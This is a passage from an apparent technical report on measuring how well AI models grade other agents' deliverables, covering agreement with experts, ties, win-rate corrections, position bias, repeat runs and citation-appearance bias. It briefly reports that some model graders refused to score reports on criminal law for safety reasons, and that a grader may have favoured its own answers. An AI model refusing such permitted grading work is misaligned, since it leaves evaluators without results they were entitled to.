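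Agreement between experts is a useful comparison, but a grader can exceed it. Suppose that on every pair, 80% of experts would prefer one deliverable and 20% the other. Two experts chosen at random would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while a grader that always picked the majority's choice would agree with a randomly chosen expert 80% of the time. A grader that only matches the agreement between experts may therefore still depart from the majority's choice fairly often.

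### Twenty-one graders on three benchmarks

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared 21 model graders from nine companies, using about 541,000 judgments collected in March and April 2026. They used three sets of short English texts. MT-Bench has 2,391 human-judged comparisons of chatbot answers, JudgeBench has 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs with a preferred and a rejected answer.

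On MT-Bench, the graders' raw agreement with people ranged from 79% to 85%, but their kappas ranged only from 0.38 to 0.51. The drop was between 33.8 and 41.3 points for every grader. Some of the results show how little the raw figures distinguish between them:

| Grader | MT-Bench, raw | MT-Bench, kappa (rank) | JudgeBench, kappa (rank) | RewardBench, kappa (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.51 (1) | 0.84 (2) | 0.90 (1) |
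| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.49 (2) | 0.88 (1) | 0.88 (4) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.47 (5) | 0.28 (20) | 0.77 (17) |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.46 (7) | 0.61 (9) | 0.88 (5) |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 0.45 (8) | 0.31 (18) | 0.75 (18) |
| Minimax M2.7 | 82.8% | 0.43 (17) | 0.72 (5) | 0.83 (10) |

Chance agreement probably explains less than half of the drop that Norman and colleagues attribute to it. They put chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one third because there are three possible verdicts. With that baseline, 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / 0.67, or about 0.78. They report a kappa of about 0.48, which corresponds to raw agreement of only 65%.

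Ties probably explain why the drop from raw agreement to kappa is so large. The raw figures leave out every comparison that people called a tie, whereas the kappas appear to include them. If so, about 20 points of the drop come from counting ties and about 17 from correcting for chance. The results on RewardBench fit this explanation. Its human labels contain no ties, and the average drop is about 10 points, close to the 9 that a chance correction alone would produce. The warning against relying on raw agreement still holds, but an evaluator who sees "85% agreement" should first check whether ties were counted.

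The graders' ranking also changed between benchmarks. In Norman and colleagues' full table, Llama 3.3 70B fell 15 places, from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench, though their summary gives the largest shift as 14 places. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked in the top four on all three benchmarks.

Part of this is noise. The 21 kappas on MT-Bench lie within 13.5 points of each other, so neighbouring ranks are less than a point apart on average. With 2,391 comparisons, the standard error of one kappa is roughly 1.5 points, and more if verdicts on the same question tend to agree. A grader could easily move several places if the study were repeated.

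The rest reflects a real difference in what the benchmarks measure. MT-Bench mostly records which answer people liked, while JudgeBench records which answer was right. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4, kappa rose from 0.31 to 0.49 to 0.61 on JudgeBench but hardly moved on MT-Bench. The newer models were much better at spotting errors, but this did little to help them predict which answers people would like. A grader for financial spreadsheets needs to spot errors, so a good score on MT-Bench is weak evidence that a model will grade them well.

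None of the three benchmarks contains slide decks, spreadsheets or long reports. Norman and colleagues turned off or limited step-by-step reasoning in models that have it, to make the graders comparable, so evaluators who leave reasoning on may get better verdicts than these figures suggest.

### What ties do to the figure

*MindTailor* (Han, Cho and Bak, 2026) reports agreement both with and without ties. MindTailor is an agent system that writes supportive replies to people who post about their mental health on Reddit. Three model graders compared its replies with those of rival systems. Five evaluators with graduate training in psychology also assessed replies to 100 posts.

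| Comparison | Ties counted | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini and experts' ratings | 64% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash and experts' ratings | 60% | 70% |
| GLM-4.5-Air and experts' ratings | 69% | 77% |
| GPT-4o mini and experts' rankings | 57% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash and experts' rankings | 49% | 58% |
| GLM-4.5-Air and experts' rankings | 63% | 69% |
| Two model graders (range of three pairs) | 66–76% | 82–91% |
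| Two people, MT-Bench in 2023 | 63% | 81% |

Dropping ties raises every figure by 6 to 18 points. The last row is a historical reference from the original MT-Bench study, which Han and colleagues use as a standard. Many later studies compare their graders with its figure of 81% agreement between two people, which excludes ties. With ties counted, two people agreed only 63% of the time. A fair comparison has to treat ties the same way in both figures.

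Dropping ties removes the pairs on which a judge was undecided, which are often the hardest. A grader could raise its agreement rate by calling a tie whenever it is unsure. Suppose experts have a preference on all of 100 pairs, and a grader calls 50 of them ties and picks the experts' choice in 45 of the rest. Its agreement is 90% with ties dropped and 45% with ties counted. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), a study of model graders for occupational tasks, recommends reporting both figures along with the share of comparisons on which the grader reached a decision.

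In the MindTailor study, the graders almost never called a tie in a single comparison. Han and colleagues combined six verdicts on each pair, three in each order of presentation, so the ties in the table are probably pairs on which the verdicts split evenly. The experts rated each reply on four five-point scales and ranked the four systems' replies instead of judging pairs, and the researchers converted both the ratings and the rankings into wins, ties and losses. Agreement differed by 6 to 12 points depending on whether the researchers used the ratings or the rankings, even though the experts and the replies were the same.

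The graders also agreed more with each other than with the experts. Han and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that their results don't depend on which grader they used, but it isn't evidence that the graders are right. Three language models with similar training may share preferences that psychologists don't have, and adding a fourth similar model would make the verdicts look more reliable without making them more accurate.

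### Long reports

The answers in MT-Bench average fewer than 200 tokens (words or parts of words), but an agent's report can be 50 times as long. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected texts with human judgments, averaging about 9,250 tokens and including research reports, scientific surveys, stories and medical reviews. They turned scores and rankings into preferences between pairs, except in one set where graders had to say whether a final answer was correct.

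The study tested eight model configurations, each with up to four kinds of prompt. Qwen3-Max did best, with 67.4% accuracy when given a reference answer to compare against. The average over all 32 combinations was 56.4%, and only 12 exceeded 60%. A coin toss would get about 50% on most of these pairs. A grader can score below 50% without consistently preferring the worse report, because giving two reports the same score counts as an error unless the experts also tied them.

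Accuracy varied greatly between types of text. On a set of Chinese research reports written by four research agents, graders with a list of criteria averaged 71%, while the human annotators had agreed with each other 68% of the time. Chen and colleagues compared the graders with the average of three experts' scores, which is steadier than one expert's opinion, so the higher figure doesn't mean that the graders were more accurate than the experts.

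On a second set of reports, kept in their original document format with tables and figures, average accuracy was only 45%. Annotators had scored these reports on logic, presentation and bias without checking the facts in detail. On the medical reviews, the graders averaged 50%. This set has only 90 distinct comparisons, so any one grader's result could be off by about 10 points, but the average is no evidence that the graders could recognise a more insightful review.

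In one example, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation was uncertain. The resulting report, about 12,000 tokens long, covered software commands and general background at length but gave only a few sentences to the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87. The model's high score seems to reflect the report's breadth, without accounting for how little it answered the question.

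Length alone did not explain the errors. Among four of the strongest graders, accuracy tended to fall as texts got longer in three of the six data sets, but not in the other three. On the stories, some graders did better with longer texts.

Some prompts exceeded the grader's context window, the limit on how much text a language model can process at once, especially when they included a reference answer and a list of criteria as well as the text to judge. Some graders also refused to score reports on criminal law for safety reasons. Chen and colleagues counted all these failures as errors, whereas Patwardhan and colleagues excluded theirs. If failures count as errors, accuracy measures how often the whole process produces a correct verdict; if they are excluded, it measures how often the grader is correct when it gives a verdict. A single accuracy figure can't show both, so studies should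 report the failure rate separately.

### Correcting a win rate with expert verdicts

Two graders can agree with experts equally often and still produce different win rates. Suppose experts prefer A's work on half the tasks and B's on the other half. A grader that agrees with them on 70% of the tasks in each half gives A a win rate of 50%, because its errors cancel out. Another grader agrees with them on 90% of the tasks where they prefer A but only 50% of the tasks where they prefer B. Its overall agreement is also 70%, but it gives A a win rate of 70%.

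Something similar may have happened in the MindTailor study. The experts ranked its replies almost level with those of a rival called MentalAgora, with average places of 2.12 and 2.14 out of four. The three graders preferred MindTailor's replies in 75% to 85% of comparisons between the two on the same underlying model. (The experts' ratings, unlike their rankings, did favour MindTailor clearly.)

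With expert verdicts on a sample of pairs, evaluators can estimate the grader's two error rates and correct for them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapted a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

Leave ties aside, and suppose the grader chooses A on 75% of the tasks where experts prefer A, and chooses B on 65% of the tasks where experts prefer B. On the other 35% of those tasks, it wrongly chooses A. If t is the share of tasks on which experts prefer A, the grader will report a win rate of

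0.75 × t + 0.35 × (1 − t) = 0.35 + 0.40 × t.

If the observed win rate is 57%, then t = (0.57 − 0.35) / 0.40 = 0.55. Experts would have preferred A's work on 55% of tasks. In general,

corrected rate = (observed rate + accuracy when experts prefer B − 1) / (accuracy when experts prefer A + accuracy when experts prefer B − 1).

The grader in this example pulls every result towards 58%. It would score two equal systems 55% to 45%, and a system that experts prefer 80% of the time would get only 67%. Differences between systems shrink to 40% of their true size, so a new version that experts prefer ten points more often gains only four points from the grader.

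Dividing by 0.40 restores these differences to full size, but it also makes the random error 2.5 times as large. With 200 tasks, the 95% margin of error around the observed 57% is about 7 points either way. After the correction, it is about 17 points, even if the two accuracy figures are exactly right.

In practice, evaluators have to estimate those figures too. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the interval that accounts for the uncertainty in these estimates. If the 75% and 65% each come from 100 expert verdicts, the margin grows to about 23 points. Even with unlimited verdicts from the model grader, the margin would still be about 16 points, because the error rates would remain uncertain.

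The 200 expert verdicts could have given a better estimate without the model. If they came from a random sample of the tasks in question, the experts' win rate would have a margin of error of only about 7 points. For a grader this weak, the correction makes sense mainly when the expert verdicts come from an earlier study and the evaluators can't afford new ones.

A method called prediction-powered inference makes better use of a fresh sample. It starts with A's win rate among the experts on the sample, then adjusts it according to the difference between the grader's win rates for A on all tasks and on the sample. If the grader's win rate for A is lower on the sample than overall, the sample was probably unfavourable to A, so the estimate goes up. Unlimited verdicts from the 75%/65% grader would improve the estimate only as much as adding about 39 expert verdicts to the 200. If the grader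 were right 90% of the time in both cases, they would improve it as much as adding about 350, so model verdicts save a lot of expert time only when the grader is already accurate.

Lee and colleagues also describe an extension to more than two categories, which is useful because deliverables often tie. To use it, evaluators need to estimate how often the grader returns "win", "tie" or "loss" for each of the three expert verdicts. This takes a large sample if ties are rare, because a random set of 200 pairs with 10% ties contains only 20 ties for estimating how the grader judges them.

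### When the correction fails

The correction divides by Youden's J, which is the sum of the two accuracy figures minus one. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the experts'. When J is close to zero, a small sampling error can move the result by tens of points.

Measuring a grader's error rates once and reusing them for later comparisons can do even more damage. Lee and colleagues showed that reuse works, even if the new tasks are easier or harder, provided that the grader's errors depend only on which work is truly better. A grader biased toward one system's style doesn't meet this condition.

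Suppose a grader agreed with experts on 75% of tasks where they preferred system A and 65% of tasks where they preferred system B. On a new pair, these rates are reversed because the grader favors B's formatting. If experts prefer the new A on 55% of tasks, the grader picks A on 0.65 × 0.55 + 0.25 × 0.45 = 47%. Correcting this figure with the old error rates gives (0.47 − 0.35) / 0.40 = 30%. The correction increases the underestimate from 8 percentage points to 25.

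Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. The study used graders to mark two models' exam answers as right or wrong, and the same formula applies to win rates. On biology questions, the grader Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on answers by Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers by Gemma 3. On mathematics, the values were closer, at 0.52 and 0.40. In biology, a comparison that applied the grader's error rates on one model's answers to both models showed the better model as worse, with a confidence interval that excluded the true value.

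In simulations, Fiedler gave one model a true lead of five points and made the grader progressively more accurate on that model's answers. When J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, correcting the results with error rates shared across both models produced more bias than not correcting them. Prediction-powered inference performed much better because it used expert labels for each model separately.

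Fiedler therefore recommends reporting J with its confidence interval for every system compared, and checking whether it differs between systems. This catches many problems, but not the one in the example with the reversed figures, where J is 0.40 for both pairs and the correction still fails badly. Evaluators should publish both accuracy figures, the raw win rate, and the number of expert verdicts behind the correction.

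Evaluators also need to calculate the uncertainty over tasks, as with any win rate. If they try several prompts or models as graders and keep the one that agrees best with experts, *Right Order, Wrong Scale* recommends measuring its agreement again on pairs that they did not use to choose it, because the chosen grader's original score is partly due to luck.

### Experts as the standard

All these methods treat the experts' verdict as the truth. Lee and colleagues state this assumption, and also assume that experts either agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. GDPval's experts often disagreed, and a majority vote of three can depend on which three are chosen. When a grader disagrees with one expert, the grader may be wrong, the expert may have made a mistake, or both may have good reasons.

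Researchers can get experts to agree more, but this doesn't always make the experts' scores a better standard. The psychologists in the MindTailor study agreed poorly at first. Han and colleagues then wrote more detailed scoring instructions and asked the evaluators whose scores differed most from the others' to reassess the most disputed replies, and the final scores were more consistent. Some of the added agreement may have come from the clearer instructions, and some from evaluators with unusual but defensible opinions moving closer to the rest.

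Some work may have no single right verdict. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) had model graders compare answers to programming problems as different users would. On the original problems, the win rate in the comparison of GPT-5.1 with GPT-4o was 9% when the graders judged as a beginner and 88% when they judged as an advanced programmer. The users were simulated, and real beginners may not have the preferences a model attributes to them. But a manager and an engineer could plausibly want different things from the same report, so a grader's agreement with one is little evidence of its agreement with the other.

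Experts and graders may also agree because they make the same mistakes. GDPval's experts often praised good formatting, and language models may favor it too, so both could overrate a polished slide deck. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* recommends checking how well a simple formula based on the words in a text predicts the experts' verdicts. If the formula does nearly as well as the grader, the grader's agreement with experts may come from surface features rather than an understanding of the work.

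Suppose experts have an hour for each comparison and rarely check the formulas in a spreadsheet. A grader that also skips the formulas will often agree with them. A better grader that checks every cell and finds a serious error they missed will disagree with them, which lowers its measured accuracy. Using the experts' verdicts to correct its win rate would then make the result less accurate.

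## Order-swap and repeat-run experiments

Evaluators can find some of a model grader's faults without experts by giving it the same pair of deliverables twice and checking whether the verdict changes. The second time, they either repeat the request exactly (a repeat run) or present the same deliverables but reverse their order (an order swap). A grader is unstable if its verdicts change in repeat runs, and it has a position bias if it tends to choose whichever deliverable comes first, or whichever comes second.

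A grader can have position bias without being inconsistent across repeat runs, and vice versa. A grader that always picks the first deliverable gives the same verdict in every repeat run, but picks a different winner whenever the order is swapped. A grader that picks at random has no position bias, but half its verdicts change in either test. Its errors pull every win rate toward 50% without favouring a system. The position-biased grader's errors favour the system whose work comes first, so if A's work always comes first, A wins every comparison.

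### Repeating the same comparison

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, compare the same pair of answers 50 times on each of 29 tasks. Both graders were already old when the study appeared in June 2026. Both answers were usually good, averaging 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so this was a harder test than most.

The study measures instability by the flip rate, the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one for that task. The flip rate averaged 13.6%, but the median was 4% for one grader and 6% for the other. GPT-4o mini gave the same verdict every time on eight tasks, and GPT-4.1 mini did so on ten. Each grader had a flip rate above 20% on eight other tasks. The highest was 56%, on a reasoning task where GPT-4.1 mini split its verdicts among the first answer, the second answer and a tie.

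The flip rate understates how often a second run would change the result. If 20% of verdicts differ from the majority, two runs disagree 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. The same calculation across all of Yagubyan's tasks gives a disagreement rate of at least 18%.

Part of this variation comes from temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. Lowering it to zero cut the average flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. Even at zero, GPT-4.1 mini had a flip rate of 50% on one task. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to variation in how the provider runs the model.

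Position bias could also have caused some flips, because the order of the answers varied at random between trials. A grader that always chose the first answer would have a flip rate of about 50%. The 13.6% flip rate may include order effects as well as instability.

The study is also weak evidence about the direction of any position bias. GPT-4o mini chose "response A" on 21 of the 29 tasks. Yagubyan interprets this as a preference for the first answer, but acknowledges that response A always came from GPT-4o mini, so the grader may have favoured its own work.

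A majority vote over several runs is more stable than a single run's verdict. A single run matched the majority verdict of all 50 runs about 87% of the time. On average, it took a vote over three runs to reach 90% agreement and 11 runs to reach 95%. On the 15 least stable tasks, it took 15 runs to reach 90%.

Repeat runs help less when estimating a win rate over many tasks. If two runs disagree 18% of the time and the systems are about level overall, two verdicts on the same task have a correlation of about 0.64. Eleven runs on each of 200 tasks would then produce 2,200 verdicts, but the win rate would be about as precise as one from 300 independent verdicts. Repeats also can't correct for the wording of the grading instructions. When Yagubyan reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases.

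### Fifteen graders in both orders

In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested 15 graders with repeat runs and order swaps, collecting over 150,000 judgments. They used answers from MT-Bench and from DevBench, a set of software design tasks. The graders compared each MT-Bench answer with one by Vicuna 13B, an early chatbot, and each DevBench answer with a human's.

The researchers used three measures:

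- Repetition stability is the average share of repeat verdicts that match the most common one. With only three runs per pair, a grader that tosses a coin scores 0.75. A score of 0.95 means that about 15% of the sets of three included a dissenting verdict.
- Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the grader prefers the same answer in both orders.
- Preference fairness runs from −1 to 1 and shows the direction of the bias. The formula simplifies to roughly the share of pairs on which the grader chose the second answer both times, minus the share on which it chose the first both times. Zero means that the two balance.

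Some graders were steady and biased at once:

| Grader | Benchmark | Stability | Consistency | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | MT-Bench | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4 | DevBench | 0.97 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | MT-Bench | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DevBench | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | MT-Bench | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | DevBench | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
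| Llama 4 Scout | MT-Bench | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| Llama 4 Scout | DevBench | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

Llama 4 Scout, one of seven further models that Shi and colleagues tested, almost never changed its verdict in a repeat run. But on DevBench it preferred the same answer in both orders for only 12% of pairs, and chose whichever answer came second for the other 88%. It would have looked like an excellent grader in repeat tests alone, or in tests on MT-Bench alone, where it showed little bias. Norman and colleagues also found steady but biased graders among the newer models they tested.

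Order effects were larger when the graders had to choose the best of three answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's consistency fell from 0.82 to 0.67, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell from 0.70 to 0.34.

### Why close contests are more vulnerable

Position bias depended strongly on how close the two answers were in quality. This makes sense because a small bias toward one position can change the verdict only if the grader has no strong preference. Suppose coming first triples an answer's odds of winning. If two answers are equally good, each wins 75% of the time when it comes first and 25% when it comes second. If one answer's odds of winning would be 20 to 1 without the bias, it wins 98% of the time when it comes first and 87% when it comes second. Assuming the grader's verdicts are independent, it would name different winners in the two orders on about 63% of the equal pairs and 14% of the unequal ones.

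However, some of the relationship that Shi and colleagues report comes from how they measured quality. They used each model's win rate against the baseline and counted every pair with inconsistent verdicts as a tie, which pulls the win rate toward 50% and makes the two models look closer. Under this rule, a model can reach a 90% win rate only if the grader is consistent on at least 80% of pairs. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work that found a similar pattern using the difference between the answers' scores, a measure that doesn't have this problem.

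The choice of grader also affected consistency. On MT-Bench, removing either the quality gap or the grader's identity from the statistical model of consistency raised the unexplained variation by about 25%. On DevBench, removing the quality gap raised it by 24%, and removing the grader's identity raised it by 153%.

The length of the answers made very little difference. But most of them were short, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same is true of a 50-page report.

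The order in which a grader sees two agents' work matters least when one agent is clearly better and most when the two are neighbours near the top of a leaderboard, which makes closely matched agents harder to rank.

### Separating the work from its position

Suppose A's work beats B's in 77% of comparisons when A comes first, but in only 40% when A comes second. To separate the effect of order from that of quality, evaluators can score each verdict +1 if the grader chooses the first deliverable and −1 if it chooses the second. When A comes first, the average score is 0.77 − 0.23 = 0.54. When B comes first, B wins 60% of the time, so the average is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20.

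Let q be the grader's preference for A's work over B's, and s its preference for the first slot, meaning the first position. If the two simply add up, then

q + s = 0.54 when A comes first

−q + s = 0.20 when B comes first.

Swapping the order changes the sign of q because A's work moves to the other slot, but s keeps its sign because it measures the preference for the first slot. Half the difference between the two scores gives q = 0.17, and half their sum gives s = 0.37. The grader prefers A's work, but it more strongly prefers whatever comes first. *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) used this decomposition to measure slot bias.

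With only one order, evaluators can't tell whether a result of 0.54 comes entirely from better work, entirely from a preference for the first slot, or from some mixture of the two. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a similar model based on odds. Running both orders is enough to estimate the average of each effect, but a grader whose average slot preference is zero may still favour the first slot on some tasks and the second on others.

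Zhang and colleagues tested three graders on 1,000 pairs of news summaries in both orders. They set the temperature to zero to limit random variation. Their October 2026 paper gives the number of pairs on which each grader's verdict changed:

| Grader | All changes | Second slot both times | First slot both times | Winner in one order, tie in the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 794 | 1 | 113 |
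| GPT-4o mini | 329 | 273 | 27 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 68 | 38 | 36 |

According to the fitted model, if two summaries were equally good and the grader didn't call a tie, Claude Haiku 4.5 would choose the second about 99% of the time, GPT-4o mini 76% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 55%. DeepSeek's figure is compatible with no bias. These estimates are approximate, since the same method estimated a bias of 1.40 for a simulated grader whose true bias was 2.0.

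Zhang and colleagues also told their graders to reply with a single letter, whereas Shi and colleagues asked theirs to give reasons. Claude Haiku 4.5 might do better if it could compare the summaries before answering, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test this.

The three graders differed greatly in the size of their bias, but all favored the answer in the second slot. Other graders favor the first. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) collected over 410,000 judgments from 21 graders, with answers shown in both orders, and found effects in both directions. In Shi and colleagues' study, GPT-4o favored the first answer on both benchmarks and Claude 3 Opus favored the second.

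Evaluators therefore can't apply the same correction to every grader, or assume that the graders' biases cancel out in a panel. Averaging the results from Zhang and colleagues' three graders would still favour the second summary.

### Four remedies

The simplest remedy is to show each pair once, in random order. If A comes first half the time, its expected win rate is (77% + 40%) / 2 = 58.5%. Putting A first on exactly half the tasks is better than tossing a coin for each one. With 200 tasks, A could easily come first 110 times by coin toss, which would raise its expected win rate by almost two points.

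Evaluators can also show every pair in both orders. If the two verdicts name different winners, they have a conflict, which they can count as a tie or drop. Counting it as a tie with half credit gives the same expected win rate as averaging the two orders. To prove this, let X be A's score when its work comes first, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and let Y be its score when its work comes second. There are four possible cases:

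| X | Y | Result for A | A's credit | (X + Y) / 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Win | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Conflict | ½ | ½ |
| 0 | 1 | Conflict | ½ | ½ |
| 0 | 0 | Loss | 0 | 0 |

The credit is always (X + Y)/2. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so A's expected credit is

(E[X] + E[Y]) / 2 = (0.77 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.585.

This holds whether or not the two verdicts are independent, but it can fail if the grader is allowed to call a tie in a single order. For example, a win in one order and a tie in the other average to 0.75, but an evaluator who requires the same winner in both orders would record a tie and give 0.5.

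The benefit of judging each pair in both orders is a more precise estimate. With 200 tasks and independent verdicts, the 95% margin of error is about 4.5 points, compared with 6.8 for one verdict per task in random order. The gain is smaller if A is consistently better on some tasks and B on others, because the second verdict then adds less information.

Dropping the conflicts gives a very different result. If the verdicts are independent, A wins in both orders on 0.77 × 0.40 = 30.8% of pairs, and B wins in both on 0.23 × 0.60 = 13.8%. The other 55.4% are conflicts. A wins 30.8 / 44.6 = 69% of the remaining pairs.

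This is an exaggeration, and the main cause is dropping the conflicts rather than position bias. A pair counts only if the same work wins in both orders, so A's odds in one order are multiplied by its odds in the other. Suppose a grader has no position bias and prefers A's work 60% of the time in either order. A wins both comparisons 36% of the time and B wins both 16% of the time, so dropping the conflicts again gives A 69%. That figure is A's share of the pairs in which the same work wins twice, while A wins 60% of all comparisons.

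The size of the exaggeration depends on how closely the two verdicts are related. If the grader always gave the same verdict on a given pair in a given order, as few as 37% of pairs could produce conflicts, with A winning both orders on 40% of pairs and B on 23%. Dropping the conflicts would then give A a win rate of 63%, while counting each conflict as half a win would still give 58.5%.

The fourth remedy is to add an order term to the Bradley–Terry model, as Davidson and R. J. Beaver did in 1977. If a and b are the two systems' strengths and f is the factor by which the first slot multiplies the odds, then

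A's odds when first = f × a/b

A's odds when second = (a/b) / f.

In the example, these odds are 0.77/0.23 = 3.35 and 0.40/0.60 = 0.67. Multiplying them eliminates f and gives (a/b)² = 2.23, so A is 1.49 times as strong as B. Dividing them gives f² = 5.02, so the first slot multiplies the odds by 2.24. With no slot effect, A would win 1.49/2.49 = 59.9% of comparisons.

| Method | Verdicts per task | A's win rate |
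|---|---|---|
| A always first | 1 | 77% |
| A always second | 1 | 40% |
| Random order | 1 | 58.5% |
| Both orders, conflicts as ties | 2 | 58.5% |
| Both orders, conflicts dropped | 2 | 69% |
| Fitted order term | 1 or 2 | 59.9% |

The fitted rate is a little higher than the half-credit rate because averaging the two orders pulls results toward 50%. Cai and colleagues proved that under this model, averaging never reverses which system is ahead. The difference is small here but can be large with a very biased grader. Suppose A would win 80% of comparisons without any slot effect, and being in the first slot multiplies a system's odds of winning by 20. A then wins 98.8% when first and 16.7% when second, for an average of 57.7%. If evaluators switched to a less biased grader, A's average win rate would rise sharply even though neither system had changed.

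An order term can be fitted even if no pair is shown in both orders. Suppose a third system, C, has strength c. A is shown first against B, B first against C, and C first against A. The odds that the work shown first wins are then f × a/b, f × b/c and f × c/a. When these odds are multiplied together, the strengths cancel, leaving f³. If the work shown first wins 60% of the time in each pairing, the odds are 1.5 each, so f is 1.5 and the three systems are equally strong.

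This method assumes that each system has a single strength. A grader with no position bias that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, each 60% of the time, would produce exactly the same results. The method also fails if evaluators compare every system only with one baseline and always put the baseline first, because no amount of data can then separate a strong baseline from an advantage for the first slot. Showing at least some pairs in both orders is the safest way to measure position bias.

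Cai and colleagues tested the order term on verdicts from their five most order-sensitive graders. They kept all the judgments in one order but only 5% of those in the other. A fit that ignored order became much worse at predicting human preferences, while fits with an order term stayed stable.

The paper's main model gives each grader one slot effect for all pairs, although the effect may vary from task to task. In a simulation where it varied widely, the correlation (Kendall's tau) between the estimated and true rankings fell from about 0.98 to 0.93. The main model also leaves out tie verdicts, but counting them as half-wins led to the same general conclusions.

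For a benchmark with a fixed set of tasks, it is usually best to grade each pair in both orders and give each system half credit when the two verdicts conflict. This method needs no statistical model, uses every pair and shows how often the verdicts conflict. Fitting a statistical model with a term for presentation order is more useful when the orders are unbalanced, or when evaluators care about the size of the gaps between systems.

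### Why conflicts don't show equal quality

A tie verdict means the grader found no difference large enough for a win, whereas a conflict consists of two clear preferences for opposite sides. If conflicts were recorded as ties, 55% of pairs in the example would count as ties even though the grader prefers A's work overall. With the more biased grader in the 80% example, the figure would be about 83%.

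On 1,000 pairs of summaries used by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 produces at least 908 ties if conflicts and changes between a winner and a tie all count as ties. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such changes on the same pairs, and the human raters' scores were tied in about 15% of judgments. Claude Haiku 4.5's high count therefore reflects its inconsistency rather than how similar the summaries are.

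A conflict doesn't prove position bias either, because an unstable grader can change its verdict even when the order stays the same. In the 77%/40% example, two runs with A first would disagree 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35% of the time, and two runs with A second would disagree 48% of the time. The average is about 42%, so most of the 55% conflict rate would occur without swapping the order. To measure how much the order adds, evaluators need repeat runs in each order as well as swaps.

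Repeat runs can't replace order swaps. Suppose that on one task, A wins a single run 77% of the time when its work comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second. With a majority vote over 11 runs, all in the same order, A would win about 98% of the time in first position and 25% in second. The vote removes much of the random variation, but it widens the gap between the two orders from 37 points to 73.

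Treating conflicts as real ties also distorts models that estimate how often systems tie. If evaluators enter the 55% of comparisons that conflict as ties, Davidson's tie model puts A about 140 Elo points ahead, the same lead as if they had dropped those comparisons. Counting each conflict as half a win for each system gives A a lead of 60 points, and fitting an order term gives 70. Evaluators should publish separate counts of conflicts and explicit ties, so that readers can tell whether the systems were close or the grader gave inconsistent verdicts.

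## Experiments on presentation and authorship

Swapping the order of two deliverables changes only their positions. Researchers can test other influences on a grader similarly, by keeping the content fixed, changing its appearance and checking whether the verdict changes. To test whether graders favour their own work, researchers have models from different companies grade the same pairs and compare the verdicts.

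### Adding citations to an unchanged answer

Agents' reports often include source titles, quoted passages and statements that the agent has checked a figure. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, tested whether such features are enough on their own for a report to win a comparison. Their benchmark, TraceJudgeBench, draws on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, and FinQA, whose questions involve calculations from company financial reports.

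One HotpotQA question asks whether the filmmakers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The plain answer is yes, with evidence that both were American. The cited version adds only a citation block that repeats the answer's source sentences. The researchers built 200 such pairs from each data set and presented them in both orders, with three wordings of the instructions. A grader that ignores appearance should rate every pair a tie.

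GPT-5.5 chose the cited version in 85.8% of the HotpotQA comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 47.2%. Nearly all their other verdicts were ties. On FinQA the figures were 83.5%, 42.3% and 44.2%. Zhao and colleagues also collected 1,000 less artificial pairs, in which two answers agreed but happened to display their sources differently. In these pairs, GPT-5.5 chose the answer that looked more heavily cited 93.5% of the time, while Claude and DeepSeek did so less than a quarter of the time.

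The researchers added different parts of the citation block separately to find out which part mattered. The table gives the altered version's win rate minus the plain version's, in percentage points.

| Addition to the plain answer | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full citation block | +74.2 | +51.5 | +46.8 |
| Source titles only | +58.8 | +28.2 | +9.5 |
| Evidence text without source labels | −83.8 | −1.2 | −16.5 |
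| Padding with no new content | −99.5 | −99.8 | −92.2 |

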